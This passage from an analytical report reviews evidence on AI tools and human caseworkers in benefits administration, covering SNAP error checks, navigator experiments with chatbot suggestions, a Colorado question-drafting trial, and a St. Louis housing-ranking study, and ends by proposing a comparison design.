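Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used federal records to simulate reviews of SNAP cases. Choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags. The simulation assumed that the AI would catch 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be correct. Chohlas-Wood found that the advantage mostly held when these assumptions were varied, but calls the technology "largely unproven" for this task.

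The simulation also assumed that AI can't detect income that leaves no trace in the file, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. Someone still has to ask about that income. The records contain only households that received SNAP, so the simulation couldn't measure whether the checks would prevent or cause wrongful denials.

#### The objections

Critics worry most about what happens after a flag. The ACLU of Michigan has asked how the state keeps wrongly flagged payments from being delayed, and whether the system makes more mistakes with complicated applications or people whose first language isn't English. Seven members of Congress from Florida objected to spending $4 million on what they called "relatively unproven" technology.

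Officials in Nevada and West Virginia, like those in Michigan, say that staff still make the decisions. That is an important difference from MiDAS, but it doesn't remove the risk. A caseworker who sees a flag may ask for another document, and a household that doesn't send it in time can lose its benefits without anyone deciding that it was ineligible. To find out how often this happens, a state would have to track the outcomes for flagged households, including those that drop out.

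An algorithm used by Arkansas cut home care for thousands of Medicaid recipients. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued the state over it, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked. Amanda Renteria, who heads Code for America, recommends testing a system in small counties first and watching for sudden drops in the number of people found eligible. A state that watches only its payment error rate would miss such a drop, or even mistake it for success.

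### When the wrong answer is "yes"

Wrongly finding a household eligible can also do harm. Escher and Banovic describe applying for benefits as stressful and invasive, and a household that gets a false "yes" may go through that for nothing. False positives can also damage public support for benefits. Escher and Banovic mention a millionaire who got SNAP and then used the experience to argue before legislators for stricter rules.

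The harm is greater if the agency repeats the mistake and pays benefits. Suppose a chatbot assumes that the mother's brother eats separately, and she copies this onto her application without noticing. But he shares the family's food, and his $1,500 in earnings puts the household over the limit. The agency might pay her about $297 a month. If it discovers the error after six months, she owes nearly $1,800 and may have to convince an investigator that she didn't lie.

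She might have to repay the money even if the agency made the mistake. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy found that the state's counties cause overpayments much more often than recipients do, but recipients must repay them regardless. Counties sometimes took years to investigate, which could increase the debt and made it harder for people to defend themselves.

Given these risks, a screener should be careful about the facts that go into an application, but it shouldn't discourage people from applying. Escher and Banovic argue that if a screener leaves out a question, it should treat everyone who could be eligible as eligible. A chatbot can follow that advice and still protect the mother from a debt by telling her, "You may qualify. Tell the agency that your brother lives with you and whether you share food, because that could change the result."

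## Comparing language models with human caseworkers

Households may ask a caseworker instead of a chatbot, but caseworkers also make mistakes. To compare the two, researchers must first decide what counts as the right answer. Studies have used caseworkers' decisions, the judgment of expert reviewers, and the results of applying coded rules to a household's facts.

These standards can give different results for the same household. Suppose Rosa and her brother share their food, he has no income, and she applies for SNAP. She misses the interview and doesn't manage to reschedule, so the agency denies her application after 30 days. An expert who checks the file would accept that decision because Rosa didn't complete the process. Coded rules applied to the pair's real circumstances would return "eligible". A chatbot that had told her she probably qualified would be right by the coded rules but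 not by the caseworker's decision.

Coded rules are usually the best standard for a screener, because its job is to tell people if they qualify, regardless of whether they later finish the paperwork. BeNYfits and the Pennsylvania audit both used them. But the code can contain mistakes, and it can't determine whether a pay cut was "unreasonable". Experts can judge that, though they are expensive and don't always agree. Caseworkers' past decisions are the weakest standard, although they are cheap and every agency has them.

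### How much depends on the caseworker

An applicant's chance of getting SNAP depends partly on which caseworker does the interview. Cook and East (2023), in *The Effect of Means-Tested Transfers on Work*, studied first-time applicants from 2013 to 2017 in an unnamed US state. Applicants called a statewide line for their interview, and caseworkers took the calls in the order they came in. Cases were therefore assigned at random within each group of specialized caseworkers, so differences in approval rates had to come from the caseworkers.

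For each of 68,901 applications, Cook and East estimated how readily the assigned caseworker approved other people, adjusting for the date and the type of case. When that measure was one standard deviation higher, the applicant's chance of receiving SNAP rose by 1.4 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 51%. The estimated difference in that chance between the caseworkers who approved others least and most readily was about 7.5 points.

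The caseworkers interviewed applicants for about 20 minutes, without a set script, and typed the answers into software that applied the eligibility rules and made the decision. Caseworkers differed mainly in whether their applicants completed the process. Incomplete or withdrawn applications accounted for 78% of denials, and a caseworker one standard deviation higher on the measure reduced the chance of such a denial by 1.3 percentage points, nearly the whole effect. Cook and East also shadowed a caseworker and saw how one who follows up less often can leave applicants to miss the deadline for documents.

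Caseworkers seem to vary in how well they get missing facts from applicants, the same skill that language models lacked in BeNYfits. Cook and East could not tell which caseworkers were more accurate, because they did not know which of the denied applicants were eligible. They also left out new caseworkers, who may vary more than experienced ones.

The state's review team checked about ten cases a month for each experienced caseworker and expected at least 90% of them to be right. But the reviewers looked only at information the caseworker had already collected, so they could easily miss a question the caseworker should have asked.

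### What the 44% figure for SNAP denials counts

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives a far more alarming figure, stating that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. If so, a model could correctly disagree with almost half of all denials. The paper cites the federal web page on case and procedural error rates, presumably the version with data for fiscal year 2022, which gives a rate of 44%.

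That rate counts faulty notices and procedures as well as wrong decisions. USDA's definition also covers households whose benefits the state ended or suspended, and it counts a case with several faults only once. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service broke down the next year's 44.5% as follows.

| What reviewers checked | Faults in fiscal year 2023 |
|---|---|
| The decision itself | 17% inaccurate |
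| Content of the notice to the household | 18% inaccurate, 15% unclear, 4% without required wording |
| Request for proof | 17% inaccurate |
| Notice of a missed interview | 17% inaccurate |
| Timing of the decision | 13% late, 3% early |
| Delivery of the notice | 7% not sent, 4% late |

The claim that 44% of denials are incorrect is therefore wrong, and 17% is much closer to what Magesh and colleagues seem to mean. Even 17% does not measure the share of rejected households that were eligible, because under the eCFR's *Review of negative cases*, a reviewer checks whether the agency's stated reason was correct. If an agency turns down a college student for having too much income when the student's income is below the limit, the denial is invalid, even though the student may still be ineligible for working too few hours. Conversely, Rosa's denial for a missed interview would pass the review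 although she and her brother qualify. Nobody knows which kind of case is more common.

The rate varies too much between states to be a simple measure of caseworkers' judgment. In fiscal year 2024, it was 43.81% nationally, 7.07% in South Dakota and 82.30% in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). A badly worded standard letter could cause thousands of correct denials to be counted as errors, so a high rate may come from a state's letters as much as from its staff. Figures from before fiscal year 2012 aren't comparable with later ones, because reviewers didn't yet check the clarity of notices or the timing of decisions.

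To use past denials as an answer key, a researcher would have to work out each household's eligibility again from the facts. For people who never finished applying, the file may not contain enough facts to do that.

### Navigators with and without a chatbot's suggestions

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, wrote 770 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California instead of using agency decisions. They drew the topics from federal records of common errors. GPT-4 helped draft the questions, and two former SNAP auditors independently confirmed each answer.

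Between May and July 2025, 125 navigators from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles each answered 45 of these questions. They had about four years of experience on average. A control group of 31 worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared a correct and an incorrect version of each suggestion in advance, so they could set the accuracy of the suggestions each navigator saw at one of ten levels from 53% to 100%.

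| Accuracy of the suggestions | Navigators | Navigators' average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The best suggestions raised the average score by 27 percentage points. Navigators who worked unaided scored well above the 20–25% expected from random guessing, but still got half of the questions wrong.

That 49% probably understates how accurate navigators are at work. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, but navigators normally use policy manuals and search engines. The questions were also deliberately hard. They came from mistakes made by eligibility workers, who specialize in a few programs, while a navigator may cover a dozen. Participants said only about half the questions resembled their daily work.

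#### The plateau

The navigators' scores rose with the suggestions' accuracy until it reached about 80%, then began to lag behind it. Above 90%, more accurate suggestions made little difference. Even when every suggestion was right, navigators scored only 65% on the hardest questions, compared with 22% for the control group. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", meaning that people do worse than they would if they accepted every suggestion.

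The researchers think the main cause is a lack of trust. The navigators did have trouble judging the chatbot's accuracy, since their ratings had almost no correlation (0.04) with its true accuracy. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not change significantly with its quality. Inattention may also have contributed, since 37% of the participants failed a demanding attention check. But those who passed showed a similar pattern, so inattention can't be the whole explanation.

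The researchers also tested a real chatbot, built by the company Nava for navigators in Los Angeles. It answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, and between 76% and 82% on the individual sets of 45. On this test, the chatbot alone did much better than navigators alone, and at least as well as navigators who had suggestions of similar quality. Applicants' questions never come with answer options, though, and the chatbot scored lower without them. On 89 questions that the researchers tried in both forms, it got 85% right as multiple choice and 76% right as open questions.

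#### Damage from wrong suggestions

For 35 of the questions, at least some navigators saw an incorrect suggestion. On these questions, the control group scored 38%. A correct suggestion raised the score to 73%, and an incorrect one lowered it to 18.5%. On the easy questions, which most of the control group got right, an incorrect suggestion cut the score from 75% to about 30%.

These numbers give a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps. Let U be the navigators' score without suggestions, C their score with correct ones, W their score with incorrect ones, and q the share of suggestions that are correct. Their average score with the chatbot is q × C + (1 − q) × W, which is higher than U when:

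q > (U − W) ÷ (C − W)

| Questions | U | C | W | Accuracy the chatbot needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% | 36% |
| Easy ones only | 75% | 85% | 29.7% | 82% |

A mediocre chatbot can therefore raise a navigator's average while making the navigator worse at what they already know. The 82% in the second row is very approximate because it comes from only four questions, but the difference between the rows is large.

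Gosciak and colleagues suggest that for the most consequential questions, such as whether someone is eligible, navigators should perhaps not use a chatbot, or should check its answers against a proper source. A ban seems too strict to me, because many eligibility questions are hard, and on hard questions correct suggestions raised the score from 22% to 68%. Showing the exact wording of the rule beside each suggestion looks more promising, because the navigator can check the suggestion against it. The researchers are testing whether this improves accuracy.

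Suggestions saved no time in the experiment. The typical navigator took 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without.

#### Facts on a card

The study does not test how navigators or models handle missing facts. Each question came with a card that listed five facts about the client, including age and disability status, and there was nobody to ask for more. In four of the 45 questions, the answer depended on the card. For example, an older client on Social Security may deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, but a client under 60 without a disability may not. Navigators did worse on these four questions than on the rest, with or without suggestions. They had the decisive fact but did not use it, which is a different mistake from failing to ask for it.

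A multiple-choice test can't measure one part of the job that people might do well. A navigator who meets the client may notice a cane, a pause before an answer about money, or a child who wasn't on the form.

### Nava's pilot in Los Angeles County

Nava tested its chatbot in real casework for 14 weeks. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that 61 caseworkers at six organizations took part, some using the chatbot and others in a comparison group. The chatbot looked up program rules in sources Nava had approved, explained them in plain language and linked to the original text. It was supposed to say it didn't know when a question was outside its scope.

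About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use fell over time and was higher at sites that processed clients quickly than at those that worked with the same people for months. When asked whether they would recommend the chatbot to colleagues, 40% were enthusiastic. The satisfaction score, which is the share of enthusiastic users minus the share of dissatisfied ones, was 11, so about 29% were dissatisfied.

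Some of the navigators' reasons for not using the chatbot have little to do with accuracy. According to Nava PBC, some navigators check eligibility only once or twice a month and forgot that the chatbot existed. Others found it quicker to give the client a phone number, or wanted details of local shelters, which the chatbot didn't have. Some worried about outdated rules and asked for a "last updated" date on every answer, which is sensible given how much of SNAP has changed since July 2025.

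Nava's headline result is that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40%. This figure appears to come from the experiment with 125 navigators, where accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points from a base of 49%, a relative improvement of about 43%. It does not show that clients in the pilot got better answers. The pilot also did not establish that the chatbot made the work easier. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's summary of the full report, says the tool reduced the effort of learning the rules, but Chen and colleagues call the evidence for this inconclusive because the sample was small and few people answered the final survey.

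### Drafting questions for Colorado adjudicators

The closest test of question-asking is a trial by Magesh and colleagues at the Colorado agency that also provided material for SPEC. In the trial, a model wrote the questions that an adjudicator would send to the claimant or the employer.

The researchers chose this task after watching adjudicators at work. Many adjudicators kept their own collections of questions in spreadsheets, and searched, copied and edited them for each claim. Bad questions can lead to further rounds of questions, each of which can add to the weeks a claimant waits for money.

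The tool had two parts. The first read the claim and suggested topics for questions, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picked from these topics and could add instructions. The second part then drafted the questions, which the adjudicator edited. Both parts used Llama 3 8B, a small model that could run inside the agency's secure system. The researchers trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples based on the work of adjudicators whom managers identified as among the most experienced.

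#### How the trial worked

1. The researchers drew 200 past claims from 94,279 in which the worker had quit.
2. Each claim went to four of the eight participating adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Adjudicators switched between the two conditions from week to week.
3. The adjudicators produced 788 drafts. In some, they decided that no further questions were necessary.
4. Six senior staff and quality reviewers compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather send. They made 1,598 comparisons.

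The comparisons also included the questions the agency sent when it first handled the claim, and model drafts that no adjudicator had edited. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

| Drafts compared | Comparisons | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool and adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear difference (p = 0.37) |
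| Model alone and historical questions | 90 | Model 54%, historical 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicator alone and historical questions | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, historical 26% (p = 0.001) |
| Adjudicator with tool and model alone | 202 | Adjudicator with tool (p < 0.001) |

The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). It made some quick cases quicker, but in complicated ones the adjudicators spent the time saved on editing. Drafts written with the tool were slightly longer, with 4.3 questions instead of 3.8. Adjudicators asked for more facts in 87% of claims with or without the tool, so it did not lead them to send needless questions.

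#### Why the comparison group matters

The adjudicators wrote equally good questions without the tool. If the researchers had compared the model only with historical questions, the tool would have looked like a success. All eight adjudicators called it useful, although only half thought it saved time.

Magesh and colleagues give three possible reasons why the trial's adjudicators did so much better than the historical record. They may have been more skilled than average, because managers helped choose them. They had no backlog, and the trial's software put all the details of a claim in one place. They may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect). Each reason suggests, but does not prove, that the tool could help more in an overworked office than it did in the trial.

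The researchers write that the model "significantly outperformed" the historical questions, but with 90 comparisons and a p-value of 0.1, the evidence for that is weak. They also say that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, but their reviewers preferred unaided adjudicators' drafts to the model's. When adjudicators had the model's draft, they sent it unchanged only 22% of the time.

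#### Differences between adjudicators

The most encouraging result is that the tool made draft quality more consistent across adjudicators. Reviewers rated two adjudicators' unaided drafts below those of their colleagues, and the tool closed that gap. These two said that it often helped them find topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when using it, and reviewers strongly preferred the resulting drafts to their unaided ones.

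If that held generally, it would address the problem Cook and East found, that the outcome depends on who takes the call. But the result comes from two people. The researchers also grouped the adjudicators by how helpful they had found the tool and, unsurprisingly, those who found it most helpful benefited most. A stronger test would rank adjudicators by the quality of their work before anyone used the tool.

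#### Questions that nobody answered

All 200 claims were old, so nobody sent the new questions. The reviewers judged how good a draft looked, and could not see whether the answers would have settled the claim or saved a round of questions. A well-written question about the wrong fact might have scored quite well. The researchers list the number of rounds, the time to a decision and the rate of appeals as outcomes for future studies.

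The model is also old and tiny by current standards. Newer open-weight models can run on an agency's own computers too, and might need much less editing. The trial is more useful to an agency as an example of how to test such a tool than as evidence of how well today's models would perform.

### Ranking homeless households in St. Louis

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) compares models directly with caseworkers' decisions. Homelessness services in St. Louis have too little housing for everyone who needs it, so they score households by vulnerability. One score comes from the VI-SPDAT questionnaire, and another measures medical frailty. Caseworkers are supposed to use the scores but can depart from them.

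The researchers tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. They gave each model the questionnaire answers of two households at a time and asked which household should get the more intensive help. They built a complete ranking from thousands of these choices. They did this twice with each model, then checked how well each ranking predicted who had received intensive housing support.

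Their measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen household that received support ranks above a randomly chosen one that did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Group | Households | VI-SPDAT | Frailty score | Llama, two runs | DeepSeek, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.51 |
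| Families | 698 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.51 |

The models predicted caseworkers' decisions no better than the existing scores did, and for single adults they did worse than the VI-SPDAT. For families and young people, hardly anything predicted the decisions.

Whether a household gets housing depends heavily on what is vacant that week, which even a perfect judge of vulnerability would fail to predict, so this result doesn't show that the models judged badly. The VI-SPDAT also has an advantage because caseworkers see it before they decide. Most importantly, there is no correct answer to compare with, because people can reasonably disagree about whether housing should go to those at greatest risk or to those it would help most. SNAP is different because everyone who qualifies can get it and the rules define who qualifies.

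#### Consistency as a better test

Researchers can measure a model's consistency without knowing the right answer. Pokharel and colleagues compared the two rankings from the same model and found rank correlations from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In each case, at least one of the two rankings must therefore be a poor guide to who needs help most. Some of the disagreement may come from the method, which compares only a sample of the possible pairs.

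Larger models were more consistent in a simpler task. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each judged ten published pairs of households ten times and mostly repeated their choices for a given pair. Their choices differed from one model to another, and were closer to those of members of the public who had done the same task than to any expert standard.

Unanswered questions were among the features most closely linked to how the two small models ranked a household, and a blank raised its position in some cases and lowered it in others. One of these questions was how long a young person had been without permanent housing. A caseworker could have asked the household, but the models had to choose between two households using only what was on the form.

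### A direct comparison on incomplete cases

BeNYfits includes a human score for a task with missing facts, but it comes from researchers who had helped build the test. The published score of 85.6% came from two of them. In the preprint, a single researcher screened 39 household-program pairs and got 35 right (89.7%). With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%. Either score shows that a careful person can do the task, but not how well a busy caseworker would do it.

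None of these studies gave models and caseworkers the same incomplete cases and let both ask questions, though such a study would be fairly easy to design.

1. Write household profiles with every fact that the rules need, and have both coded rules and SNAP experts determine eligibility. Discard or discuss the cases where they disagree.
2. Give the screener only a short opening message, such as "I live with my two kids and my brother and make $2,400 a month. Can I get SNAP?"
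3. Have people play the applicants. They would answer what the screener asks, volunteer nothing important, and sometimes say that they don't know.
4. Assign each profile at random to a caseworker alone, a model alone, and a caseworker who has the model's help. Let the caseworkers use their usual manuals and websites.
5. Allow "yes", "no", a conditional answer or a deferral that names the missing fact.

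The profiles should come in pairs that look alike but need different treatment, such as the mother's family with the brother earning $900 in one profile and $1,500 in the other. The researchers could then see whether people, like the models in the medical tests, decide too early when they already have many relevant facts.

A comparison should mainly measure wrongful exclusions and wrongful inclusions, counted separately, and whether the screener asked for the decisive fact. It should also record the time taken and the number of questions. Several caseworkers should interview the same household, as in Colorado, to show how much their results vary, because a model that is no better than the average caseworker might still help people who would otherwise get the least thorough one. Each model should also repeat its interviews to show how much its own results vary.

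Actors can't show how many real applicants would give up, or what they would tell a machine but hide from a person. To find out, an agency could randomly assign which kind of interview it offers each real applicant and have a specialist establish the facts afterwards. That would be slower and more expensive than using actors, and the agency would have to make sure that nobody lost benefits because of a bad interview.

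The version with actors would take little caseworker time. Each group needs about 200 interviews to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 90% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, and somewhat more because interviews by the same caseworker tend to resemble each other. Interviews averaged 20 minutes in the state Cook and East studied, so 200 would take about 67 hours, or little more than a working day for each of eight caseworkers.
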